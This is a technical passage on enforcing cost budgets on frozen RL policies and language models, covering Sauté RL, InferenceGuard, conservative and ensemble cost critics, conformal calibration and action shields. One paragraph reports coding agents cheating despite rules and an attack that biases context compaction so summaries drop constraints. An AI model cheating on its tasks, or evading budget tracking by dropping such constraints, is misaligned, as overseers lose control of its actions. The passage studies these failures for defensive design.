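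Two features of PbCRL's cost complicate its use in a running total. The labels depend on the limit, so an operator who wants a different budget needs new labels. Since safe episodes have totals below 0, some of their steps must have negative costs, which would add to the remaining budget instead of reducing it.

### The running budget

Once a cost signal exists, keeping a running total requires no learning. The program around the policy can subtract each cost from the remaining budget, as it does for the Constrained Decision Transformer, but save the result for a check outside the network instead of only feeding it to the network.

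Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget part of the decision problem. They add a variable $z$ to the state, which evolves as

$$z_0 = b, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is plain subtraction. With discounting, later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. After a cost of 1, a budget of 10 leaves 9, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ that covers a cost of 10 at the next step. The reward then depends on $z$:

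$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is infinite in the theory and a large number in practice.

This turns a limit on the average into a limit on every episode. If costs are never negative, an episode that goes over budget stays over budget, so keeping the final total within budget is the same as keeping $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a positive probability of going over budget has an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy with a finite expected return must stay within budget with probability one (almost surely).

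For single courier trips with a budget of 0.1, this stricter constraint would rule out the fast route, because one incident has a cost of 1. If the operator instead allows one incident per day of ten trips, which is the same average, the courier can take the fast route until the first incident and the slow route for the rest of the day. An outside counter can enforce the same switch on the frozen imitator by replacing its choice with the slow route once the budget is used up.

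| Policy over ten trips, budget 1 | Return | Mean cost | Days over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on a random third of trips | 73.3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Fast until the first incident, then slow | 73.0 | 0.97 | 0% |
| Frozen imitator | 84.0 | 1.80 | 56% |
| Frozen imitator with counter and slow fallback | 71.5 | 0.86 | 0% |

For the first two policies, the stricter guarantee lowers return by 0.3 per day. The counter provides this guarantee for the imitator without a critic, but only because no trip can incur a cost of more than 1, the courier learns of each incident before the next trip, and the slow route has no risk. If the slow route could also cause incidents, no rule could keep every day within budget. Brahmanage and Kumar's warning about exact budget tracking in stochastic environments applies to such cases.

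Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite $n$ the new problem satisfies a Bellman equation and its best policy depends only on the state and $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. The proof assumes bounded costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously. Because the change is a wrapper around the environment, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Varying the starting value of $z$ trains one policy for many budgets.

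Only the counter still works with a frozen policy. The penalty works by changing what a policy learns, so if the weights are fixed, another component has to act on $z$.

### InferenceGuard

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, built such a component for language models. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and treats writing a response as a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. A reward model rates the helpfulness of the finished response, and the task cost is the negative of this rating. A separate cost model measures harm, and a tracker $z$ starts at a budget of 10 and follows Sootla and colleagues' recursion.

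A tracker gives no warning before the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues tried adding one to methods that choose each token separately and found it ineffective, because $z$ doesn't influence the choice until it changes sign, and by then the method can't recover. InferenceGuard adds a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that makes predictions about the finished response. Its inputs are $z$ and the language model's hidden states, so the method requires access to the model's internals. One output estimates the probability that $z$ will still be positive at the end of the response, and the other predicts the final task cost.

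To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five responses from the base model for each training prompt and scored them. The critic learns to predict the final sign of $z$ and the discounted task cost, so training is ordinary supervised learning. Keeping these two targets separate lets an operator change the penalty $n$ without retraining.

At deployment, InferenceGuard uses a form of beam search, which develops several candidate responses in parallel:

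1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the base model.
2. Score each one. An unfinished response receives its predicted task cost if the critic gives it more than a 50% chance of ending within budget, and the penalty $n$ otherwise. A finished response receives its actual task cost if $z > 0$, and $n$ otherwise.
3. If every candidate fails, sample again, blocking the tokens that failed candidates had at the same positions.
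4. Keep the best quarter and continue from them, up to 128 tokens in total.

If the cost model can score unfinished text, the search can use $z$ directly, with or without the critic. If costs are available only for finished responses, $z$ is uninformative until the end, and the search must rely on the critic alone to compare candidates before then.

The safety theorem covers the problem with an infinite penalty. If that problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, the policy keeps responses within budget almost surely, for the same reason as in Sauté RL. An earlier theorem shows that a policy that is optimal over hidden states is also optimal over text, which justifies planning with hidden states instead of text. It assumes that the hidden states and $z$ determine the costs and transitions, that the penalised task cost is bounded, non-negative and lower semi-continuous (a weak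 form of continuity), and that transition probabilities vary continuously.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for measuring harmful responses. They used two base models, Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which did. The safety rate in the table is the share of responses within budget, or one minus the violation rate. Best-of-N samples many full responses and keeps the best, while ARGS scores one token at a time. The fixed multiplier adds five times the safety cost to the task cost.

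| Method | Alpaca: safety rate | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safety rate | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| ARGS with cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| Best-of-N with tracker (200 samples) | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search with fixed multiplier | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search with tracker | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
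| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

On Alpaca, the beam search with a fixed multiplier had a lower mean cost than the other beam search, −1.02 against 0.64, but kept fewer responses within budget, so a low mean does not ensure that each response meets the limit. Most of InferenceGuard's further gain on Alpaca probably comes from resampling after failures, since the version without a critic already reaches 88.1%. With the critic, the search took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, against 1.1 for the base model.

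Nine percent of Alpaca's responses still went over budget despite the theorem, which describes an exact optimum. The search examines only a limited number of candidates and relies on a critic trained on the base model's own continuations. If the last round of sampling also fails, the search continues with the failed candidates because the algorithm has no fallback, such as a fixed refusal within budget, which would have been simple to add.

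The 100% result for Beaver also calls for caution. The same cost model guided the search, supplied the critic's labels and scored the results, so any harm it fails to detect is missing from all three. It also produces negative costs, with a mean of −2.94 for the guarded Beaver model, although the argument for the tracker relies on costs never being negative. A long harmless opening could therefore lower the running total enough to offset a harmful ending. Setting negative costs to zero would prevent this, but the budget would then need recalibrating.

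### How the count goes wrong

The counter is exact only if each cost arrives before the next action. If costs arrive five steps late and no action costs more than 1, the last five actions may have added up to 5 units that the counter doesn't yet include. Allowing one more action when the counter shows 1 unit left can then take the total 5 over budget. An operator can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost before each action and releasing the difference once the real cost is known. Reservation doesn't help with costs that nobody observes, because the counter still shows that part of the budget as unused. An operator can look for unobserved costs by having people label a random sample of episodes and comparing the violation rate they find with the counter's.

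An agent that keeps the tally in its own transcript can lose it. When a transcript nears the maximum length the model can read (its context window), most agent programs replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating and checked whether each summary kept them. Although the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, and a budget is closer to the second kind.

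These experiments tested written rules rather than numerical tallies. They also don't show that losing a rule causes violations, since the cheating in Salle and colleagues' runs began before the first compaction. Still, if a summary keeps the budget but drops the costs so far, the agent starts again with the full budget. An attacker may cause this deliberately. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases compaction so that the summary leaves out a legitimate constraint. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting constraints and storing them separately from the summary. For a budget, the program that executes the actions should hold the counter in storage the agent can't edit, and restate the remaining amount after every compaction. The counter should also survive a restart, unless the operator has decided that a restart begins a new episode.

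Splitting a long task among several agents, each with a fresh context, reduces the need for compaction but makes the budget harder to track. Suppose four agents share a budget of 10 deleted files and would delete 6, 4, 3 and 1 files to do their tasks, or 14 in total.

| Bookkeeping | Files deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own counter starting at 10 | 14 | Over by 4, though every counter shows at least 4 left |
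| Each agent gets a quarter of the budget (2.5) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Within budget, but 3 permitted deletions go unused |
| Agents read a shared counter, act, then subtract | Up to 13 | With 1 left, all four can read it and delete a file before any of them subtracts |
| Agents reserve from a shared counter before acting | 10 | Exactly on budget |

In the first row, an audit of each agent's log would find a violation rate of zero, because the overspending appears only in the combined total. The last row requires the program to check the counter and subtract the reservation in a single operation that no other agent can interrupt. It also requires an upper bound on each action's cost before the agent acts. A rule can supply that bound for deleting one file, but a cost critic has to supply it for an action whose harm depends on what follows.

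## Training a cost critic separately and making it pessimistic

An agent might change a password and lock people out an hour later. A safety check can reserve budget for that harm in time only by predicting it, so adding a check to a frozen policy requires training a cost critic on recorded episodes. The developer has to choose what the critic predicts, what inputs it takes and which policy its predictions assume will act next. They also have to allow for its errors, which tend to underestimate the harm.

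### What the critic predicts

The simplest target is the immediate cost, recorded at the same step as the action. A model of immediate cost stays valid whatever policy acts next, because it doesn't predict later costs. It is therefore enough for deleted files, but it misses the courier's tunnel, where the cost comes at a later step.

A second option is to use the cost-to-go from logged episodes as the label. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a critic this way for an offline sequence model. The critic takes a window of recent states and actions as input, and training minimises the squared error between its output and the cost that actually followed. For the courier, 30% of fast trips have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0, so the best prediction is 0.3. The labels contain no predictions, so an error at one step can't spread to others through them. But they are noisy,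 and after 100 fast trips the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05. Rare incidents may also be missing from the data. An incident that happens on average once in 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of never appearing in a log of 1,000.

SaFormer also penalises any prediction that rises from one step to the next, because costs are never negative and so the cost-to-go can't rise within an episode. But the expected cost-to-go, which averages over episodes, can rise. The imitator's expected cost is 0.18 while the courier is loading the van and 0.3 once the courier picks the fast route. With a heavy penalty, both estimates would settle at 0.225, which understates the fast route's cost by a quarter. It is safer to leave the penalty out in an unpredictable environment.

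Logged cost-to-go reflects only the continuations in the log. A Bellman target, which is the immediate cost plus the critic's own prediction for the next step, can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose every logged trip from the depot along the fast road went through the tunnel, while some trips from another depot turned off just before it. The logged cost-to-go for taking the road from the depot is 0.3, but a Bellman critic evaluating a courier who takes the road and then turns off predicts 0. However, any error in the prediction for the next step becomes part of the target for the current one.

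Bellman critics usually discount later costs, but a running budget usually counts them in full. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 that arrives 200 steps later adds only 0.13 to the prediction. A check that compares this prediction with an undiscounted budget will allow too much cost, so $\gamma$ should be 1 or very close to it.

Labels that arrive once per episode make either kind of training harder. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from episodes in which an expert marked the first unsafe step, and infers a cost for every step from those marks. It argues that these dense costs are a better-conditioned regression target for a critic than a single signal at the end. The running counter must use the same costs. If an incident at step 10 has a cost of 1 and the method spreads it evenly over ten steps, the critic predicts a remaining cost of only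 0.2 at step 9. A counter that records cost only when the incident happens will have subtracted nothing by then, so the check will miss 0.8 of the cost.

### What the critic reads

A critic that reads observations works at any access level. It still works if the developer replaces the base policy's network, though its predictions may need updating. When hazards are hidden, as in the SafeDarkRoom grid world, the critic needs the history as well as the current observation.

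Hidden states can provide a ready-made summary of that history. InferenceGuard's critic uses the language model's hidden states. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) built a critic that takes the output of SCARED's history encoder as input. They trained the critic during pretraining, together with a model that predicts the next encoded state, reward and cost, so the encoder learned features that help predict cost.

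Someone who receives frozen weights can only train new layers on top of the existing activations, which may lack the information needed to predict costs. For example, if the couriers in the logs ignored ice on the road, imitating them did not require the network to represent the ice. To test whether the activations help, one can train one critic on observations and another on observations plus activations, then compare their errors on held-out episodes.

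A critic on hidden states can also be oversensitive to small changes in them. In SafeDarkRoom, replacing the actual encoded state with the predicted one changed the state by only 0.0025 on average, but it changed the critic's estimate by 0.36 on its own cost scale. In the two robot tasks with hidden obstacles, the states changed about three times as much, and the estimates changed by less than 0.1.

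If the base policy takes a cost-to-go target as input, the critic needs that target as input too. The policy takes more risks when the target is higher, so its future cost in the same situation can vary with the target.

### Whose future the critic predicts

If the training data come from the base policy acting alone, a cost critic predicts what would happen without the check.

For a day of ten courier trips with a budget of one incident, a critic fitted to the imitator's records predicts a cost of $0.3 + 9 \times 0.18 = 1.92$ if the day starts with the fast route and 1.62 if it starts with the slow one. Both exceed the budget, so a check using these predictions would reject even the slow route. With the counter and slow fallback added, however, the imitator never goes over budget. Its expected cost is then 0.88 after a fast start and 0.83 after a slow one, because it takes no fast trips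 after the first incident.

The prediction can also be too low. If the fallback is to stop the van at the roadside, the check puts the van in a situation that the imitator never encountered, and the critic has no data on what happens there.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, argue for training on the actions that the system actually executes. Their filter makes the smallest change to a robot's proposed action that satisfies a safety condition. They record both the proposed and the executed action but train the critic on the executed one. Writing $F(s,a)$ for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$, the equivalent target for a cost critic is

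$$y_t = c_t + \gamma\, Q_C\big(s_{t+1},\, F(s_{t+1}, a')\big), \qquad a' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

The executed action produced the recorded next state, so a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the policy and filter together. When the filter replaces a proposal, a critic trained on proposals attributes the result to an action that never took place. If a filter replaces half of the courier's fast proposals with the slow route, "fast" has a mean cost of 0.15 instead of 0.3 in a log of proposals. The better the filter works, the safer the fast route appears, and a check that retrains on this log will start to allow it. Kushwaha and Biron's critic predicts reward, but the argument depends only on which action produced the recorded outcome, so it should hold for cost too.

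The frozen case is harder than Kushwaha and Biron's for two reasons. Their policy kept learning, and on one task the filter ended up changing only about 0.02% of its actions. A frozen policy never adapts, so the gap between proposed and executed actions remains. Their filter also didn't depend on the critic. When the check uses the critic's estimates, retraining the critic changes the check, which changes the future the critic should predict. An operator can alternate between running the system and retraining the critic until the share of changed actions levels off, but their result doesn't guarantee that it will.

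Kwon and colleagues compute the critic's Bellman targets using the policy's own next actions, without the shield. The critic therefore doesn't account for the future costs the shield will prevent, so its cost estimates tend to be too high if the shield works.

### Why estimates come out too low

Random errors in a critic don't cancel when something selects the lowest estimate. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the effect for a Bellman target that uses the next action with the lowest predicted cost. If each estimate has an error $\epsilon_a$ with mean zero, then

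$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a} \big(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.3, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is too low three times in four, so the lower of the two averages 0.25. Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates in two standard constrained algorithms with the true mean cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. An operator can run the same comparison on a new critic.

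A critic that averages over a frozen policy's next actions avoids this bias during training. The bias returns if the training targets include a filter that favours actions with low predicted cost. It also returns whenever the finished check selects among several candidate actions.

Missing data cause a different error. Suppose the logged couriers never drove fast in snow. The critic still gives that action an estimate, perhaps a low one like 0.05 because every snowy trip in the log was slow and uneventful. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that next actions from outside the data cause large errors in a reward critic's Bellman target. The same happens with costs. An external check is especially prone to this error because it evaluates alternatives to the base policy's usual actions, and those alternatives have the least data.

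### Ways to raise the estimate

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, introduced a critic that deliberately overestimates danger. In their setting, the cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, so the critic predicts the probability of failure. They took the loss from conservative Q-learning, a method for keeping reward estimates low, and reversed its sign:

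$$\min_{Q}\ w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\ a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the log, $y$ is the Bellman target and $w$ sets the amount of pessimism. The last term is ordinary critic training. The bracket lowers the estimate for logged actions and raises it for actions that the policy $\pi$ would choose. If the critic stores a separate number for each action and the targets are fixed, the minimum is at

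$$Q(s,a) = y + w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\mu(a \mid s)$ is how often the log contains action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose only 10% of logged trips were fast, but the policy drives fast 60% of the time. With $w = 0.02$, the fast route's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the slow route's falls slightly below zero. The average over the policy's choices is therefore too high, but the estimate for an individual action can still be too low.

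If the log comes from the frozen policy itself, the ratio is 1 for every action and the pessimism disappears. The second expectation should then use the actions that the check may execute instead.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

$$p_0 + e + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\, g\,\sqrt{2d}}{1-\gamma} - h\right).$$

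In this bound, $p_0$ is the permitted failure probability, $e$ is sampling error, $h$ is the critic's average overestimation, $d$ limits the size of the update, and $g$ is the largest expected change in failure risk at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $d$ and $g$ equal to 0.01, the fraction inside the bracket is 0.14, and the factor in front raises it to 14. A bound on a probability is useful only below 1, so $h$ would have to be close to 0.14. The theorem also assumes that the policy learns through constrained updates, so it doesn't apply to a frozen policy.

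In simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. An ensemble-based critic also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Failures occurred even with the permitted probability set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early on. It learns only from failures, so it can't predict them until its data includes some.

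An ensemble trains several critics from different random starting points and uses the highest estimate:

$$Q_C^{+}(s,a) = \max_{i=1,\dots,M} Q_{C,i}(s,a).$$

Kwon and colleagues use four critics. To see whether taking the maximum of their estimates helps, they counted the steps on which the estimate was at least the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. An upper bound on future cost should meet this condition.

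| Environment | Average of four critics | Maximum of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with hidden obstacles | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot with hidden obstacles | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car robot with hidden obstacles | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah speed task | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant speed task | 88.6% | 89.9% |

The maximum did worse in two environments, probably because each step's estimate includes the next step's estimate, which the maximum also raises. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. If every critic learned from a log without fast trips in snow, they may all predict 0.05 for such a trip.

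Pessimism can also reduce reward substantially. On the HalfCheetah speed task, Kwon and colleagues' shield reduced mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35 and return from 253 to 154. The budgets ranged from 0 to 5 and averaged about 2.5, so the unshielded policy's mean cost was already below the average budget. Kwon and colleagues suggest that large errors in predicting the encoded states made the shield too cautious. Their shield also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the cost estimate, which offsets some of the pessimism.

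A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future cost instead of its mean. In COX-Q, the algorithm that Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) describe in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, several critics each predict evenly spaced quantiles. The algorithm pools and sorts all the predictions, drops the lowest $k$ and averages the rest. With $L$ predictions in total, sorted as $q_{(1)} \le \dots \le q_{(L)}$, the estimate is

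$$Q_C = \frac{1}{L-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{L} q_{(i)}.$$

Ten accurate quantiles for the courier's fast route are seven zeros and three ones. Their mean is 0.3, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 0.375. A check could instead use a single upper quantile, but the 90% quantile here is 1, so even with a perfect critic the check would reject the fast route under any budget below 1. Upper quantiles therefore suit a limit on each episode better than a limit on the average. COX-Q also computes a deliberately low cost estimate to encourage exploration during training, and an external check should not copy that estimate.

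Raising every estimate makes the system timid in safe places too. Gao and colleagues instead raise estimates near past trouble. They store unsafe states in a memory and add a term $\beta c^I$ to the Bellman target, where

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in N(s)} \frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s) - f(s_i)\rVert^2 + \xi}}.$$

The sum covers the stored states nearest to $s$, $f$ is a random projection that shortens the state vector, and $\xi$ is a small constant. The added cost is highest where $s$ closely matches several stored states. The algorithm lowers $\beta$ when estimates become too high. The method can't detect hazards that nobody has encountered yet.

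### Calibrating on held-out episodes

None of these methods determines how much pessimism is enough. Conformal calibration sets a margin from the critic's errors on episodes that it didn't train on. Kushwaha and Biron use it for errors in a model's one-step predictions. The same reasoning works for a cost critic with one score per episode:

1. Run $n$ new episodes. For each one, find the largest amount by which the actual cost-to-go exceeded the critic's prediction at any step.
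2. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$ and set the margin $\rho$ to the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the margin is infinite.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the actual cost-to-go in a new episode then stays at or below $Q_C + \rho$ at every step. The proof assumes the scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the $n$ old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and it exceeds the $k$th old score with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds even if the critic is arbitrarily bad, but the margin will then be large.

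Calibrating each step separately needs far more data than calibrating one score per episode. Kushwaha and Biron consider 1,000 steps with two constraints and a total miss rate of 2%. Each check may then fail only once in 100,000 times, so the margin is infinite with 2,000 calibration samples. With one score per episode, 49 episodes are enough for a finite margin at the same total miss rate.

Exchangeability fails when the calibration episodes come from different conditions than the deployment episodes. Kushwaha and Biron warn that it fails in their setting, because they collect calibration data once while the policy keeps learning. Freezing the policy removes that source of change, but adding a check introduces another. An operator should therefore calibrate with the check running, fix the margin, and test it on fresh episodes. During deployment, the share of episodes with scores above $\rho$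 should stay near or below $\alpha$. This monitoring covers only executed actions, because nobody observes what a blocked action would have cost.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If 10% of trips are fast, only 3% of all trips have an incident. A critic that predicts 0 for every trip would satisfy a 95% guarantee with no margin, even though it is wrong about the fast route, which is the one that matters.

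### Three critics for the fast route

Suppose three critics score the fast route at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.4, and the budget is an average of 0.1 per trip. The mean score is 0.25 and the maximum is 0.4. If a check limits the share of fast trips to the budget divided by the estimate, the limit is 40% with the mean and 25% with the maximum.

Because the budget applies to an average, the calibration has to use averages too. The operator runs 19 batches of 100 fast trips and subtracts the critics' mean of 0.25 from each batch's mean cost. At a miss rate of 10%, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the margin is the second-highest of the 19 differences. If the true cost is 0.3, the batch with that difference might have a mean cost of 0.36, so the margin is 0.11 and the estimate is 0.36. If the true cost is 0.05, the batch's mean might be 0.08, so the margin is −0.17.

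| True cost of the fast route | Estimate used | Value | Fast trips allowed | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Mean of three critics | 0.25 | 40% | 0.120 | 7.60 |
| 0.3 | Maximum | 0.40 | 25% | 0.075 | 7.00 |
| 0.3 | Mean plus calibrated margin | 0.36 | 28% | 0.083 | 7.11 |
| 0.05 | Mean of three critics | 0.25 | 40% | 0.020 | 7.60 |
| 0.05 | Maximum | 0.40 | 25% | 0.013 | 7.00 |
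| 0.05 | Mean plus calibrated margin | 0.08 | 100% | 0.050 | 10.00 |

When the true cost is 0.3, using the mean makes the courier exceed the budget, while using the maximum keeps it within budget but lowers return by 0.33. When the true cost is 0.05, the courier could drive fast on every trip and earn 10. Using the maximum then lowers return by 3 per trip, even though no violation was possible. The calibrated margin avoids this loss because it can be negative.

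But calibration used 1,900 fast trips, enough to estimate the route's cost without a critic. Critics are useful when there are too many situations to test one by one, and the same margin then has to be used for all of them. If those 1,900 trips were in dry weather and the critics' mean for a snowy trip is also 0.25, the margin of −0.17 lowers that estimate to 0.08, even if the true cost in snow is 0.4.

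## Blocking or reweighting actions by predicted cost

A calibrated cost critic can predict that an action will exceed the budget, but a frozen policy will take the action anyway. The most direct remedy is to check each action before the policy takes it, and block it if its predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget.

### Sampling, scoring and filtering

At each step, the program around the base policy does the following:

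1. Sample several candidate actions from the base policy without executing them. If there are only a few possible actions, list them all.
2. Score each candidate with the cost critic.
3. Drop every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold, usually the remaining budget.
4. Choose among the rest, either in proportion to the base policy's probabilities or by predicted reward.
5. If none remain, use a fallback action.

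Sampling several actions requires access only to the policy's actions, as long as the program can query the policy repeatedly in the same situation and get different actions. The original decision transformer always gives the same action, so the check can only execute it or fall back. Sampling also restricts the check to actions that the base policy might propose. If a driving policy never brakes, drawing more samples won't produce a braking action.

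A hard threshold on each action is too strict when the budget limits the average cost. The courier's fast route has a predicted cost of 0.3, which exceeds the budget of 0.1, so the check always blocks it. The imitator then earns 6 per trip, while the constrained optimum earns 7.33 by driving fast on a third of trips. Limiting every action to a cost of 0.1 keeps the average within budget, but it rules out mixing low-cost and high-cost actions.

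A budget of one incident per day of ten trips recovers some of this loss. The amount depends on whether the critic is fitted to the imitator alone or to the imitator and the check together. A critic fitted to the imitator alone adds 0.18 to its prediction for every later trip, so the check allows the fast route only on the last four trips of the day. A critic fitted to both predicts a total below 1 until the first incident, so the check blocks nothing before then.

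| Threshold over ten trips | Return | Mean cost | Days over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each trip | 60.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Remaining daily budget, critic for the imitator alone | 67.3 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Remaining daily budget, critic for the imitator and check | 71.5 | 0.86 | 0% |

The last row matches the plain counter with a slow fallback, so the critic adds nothing here. It helps when an action can commit the agent to costs that the counter would record only later.

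### From safety critics to SaFormer

Researchers developed this procedure for policies that were still learning. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to predict the probability of failure, then used it to exclude risky actions while the policy learned a new task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a conservative critic in a similar way. Their agent resampled actions until it found one with a low enough predicted risk. If it found none, it took the action with the lowest predicted risk.

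*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced resampling with a second policy. The task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy is trained to reduce predicted risk. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. This method suits a frozen base policy, because the recovery policy can learn without changing it. However, the recovery policy needs data from situations close to failure, and logs from a competent imitation policy may contain few of them.

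SaFormer extended the check to sequence models. Its network takes the cost limit and the cost-to-go as inputs and samples several targets for the reward still to come, then one action for each target. The critic drops the actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and the agent executes the action with the highest reward target among those left. Zhang and colleagues added the critic's check because they considered it impractical to enforce a hard constraint through the network's cost inputs alone.

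Choosing the highest reward target makes the critic's errors matter more. Zhang and colleagues assume that reward and cost are at least weakly correlated, so the most rewarding action that passes will often be close to the cost threshold, and it may have passed only because the critic underestimated its cost. Sampling from the passing actions in proportion to the base policy's probabilities doesn't favour underestimated actions, but it gives up some reward.

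### The latent Q-barrier shield

Kwon and colleagues added a check of this kind to SCARED, the in-context learner that takes a cost-to-go target. Their shield scores each candidate by how much of the budget would be left over:

$$b_t(a) = B_t - Q_C^{+}(z_t, a).$$

Here $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $z_t$ is the encoded history and current state, and $Q_C^{+}$ is the highest prediction among the cost critics. The quantity $b_t$ is called a barrier because it is non-negative when the predicted cost is within the budget.

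The hard version of the shield keeps the candidates with $b_t(a) \ge 0$ and renormalises the base policy's probabilities over them. If none pass, it executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The soft version, which Kwon and colleagues use by default, keeps every candidate but gives it the weight

$$w(a) = \pi(a)\, \exp\!\big(-[-b_t(a)]_+\big).$$

A candidate that fits the budget keeps its full weight, one that exceeds it by 1 unit keeps 37%, and one that exceeds it by 3 units keeps 5%. The shield then samples an action in proportion to these weights. If every candidate exceeds the budget by the same amount, the weights all shrink by the same factor and the base policy's probabilities don't change, however large the excess. In continuous tasks, the formula omits $\pi(a)$ because the candidates are already samples from the base policy.

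For single courier trips, the fast route exceeds the budget by 0.2, so it keeps 82% of its weight. The imitator's share of fast trips falls from 60% to 55%, and the mean cost is 0.165, still above the budget of 0.1. Multiplying the exponent by 5.5 would reduce the share of fast trips to one in three, which is the constrained optimum. But a policy that drove fast on 90% of trips would need a factor of 14.5. An operator would therefore have to search for the right factor, as the primal-dual loop does for its multiplier.

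#### The one-step theorem

The theorem asks whether an action that passes now will leave another passing action at the next step. Let $m_t = \max_a b_t(a)$ be the largest margin among the candidates. For any action $a_t$ that the shield executes,

$$m_{t+1} \ \ge\ b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon.$$

The term $\Delta_t$ measures how far the critic falls short of an upper bound on cost:

$$\Delta_t = \Big[c_t + \min_{a'} Q_C^{+}(\hat z_{t+1}, a') - Q_C^{+}(z_t, a_t)\Big]_+.$$

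Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is a learned model's prediction of the next encoded state. The other term allows for errors in that prediction. The theorem assumes that the predicted state is within $\varepsilon$ of the actual one, and that the critic's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states.

Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the critic predicts a cost of 3, so the margin is 2. The action incurs a cost of 1, and the lowest predicted cost among the candidates in the predicted next state is 2.5. The critic should have predicted at least 3.5, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.5. In the actual next state, the lowest predicted cost is 2.6, which is 0.1 higher. The remaining budget is now 4, so the new margin is $4 - 2.6 = 1.4$, which equals the old margin minus both errors.

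If both errors are zero and the first step has a passing candidate, every action that passes the hard check leads to a step where another action passes, so the episode stays within budget. Training the critic on the unshielded policy's future costs also helps. In a deterministic environment, an accurate critic of this kind predicts the immediate cost plus the average future cost over the policy's next actions, and at least one of those actions has a future cost no higher than that average.

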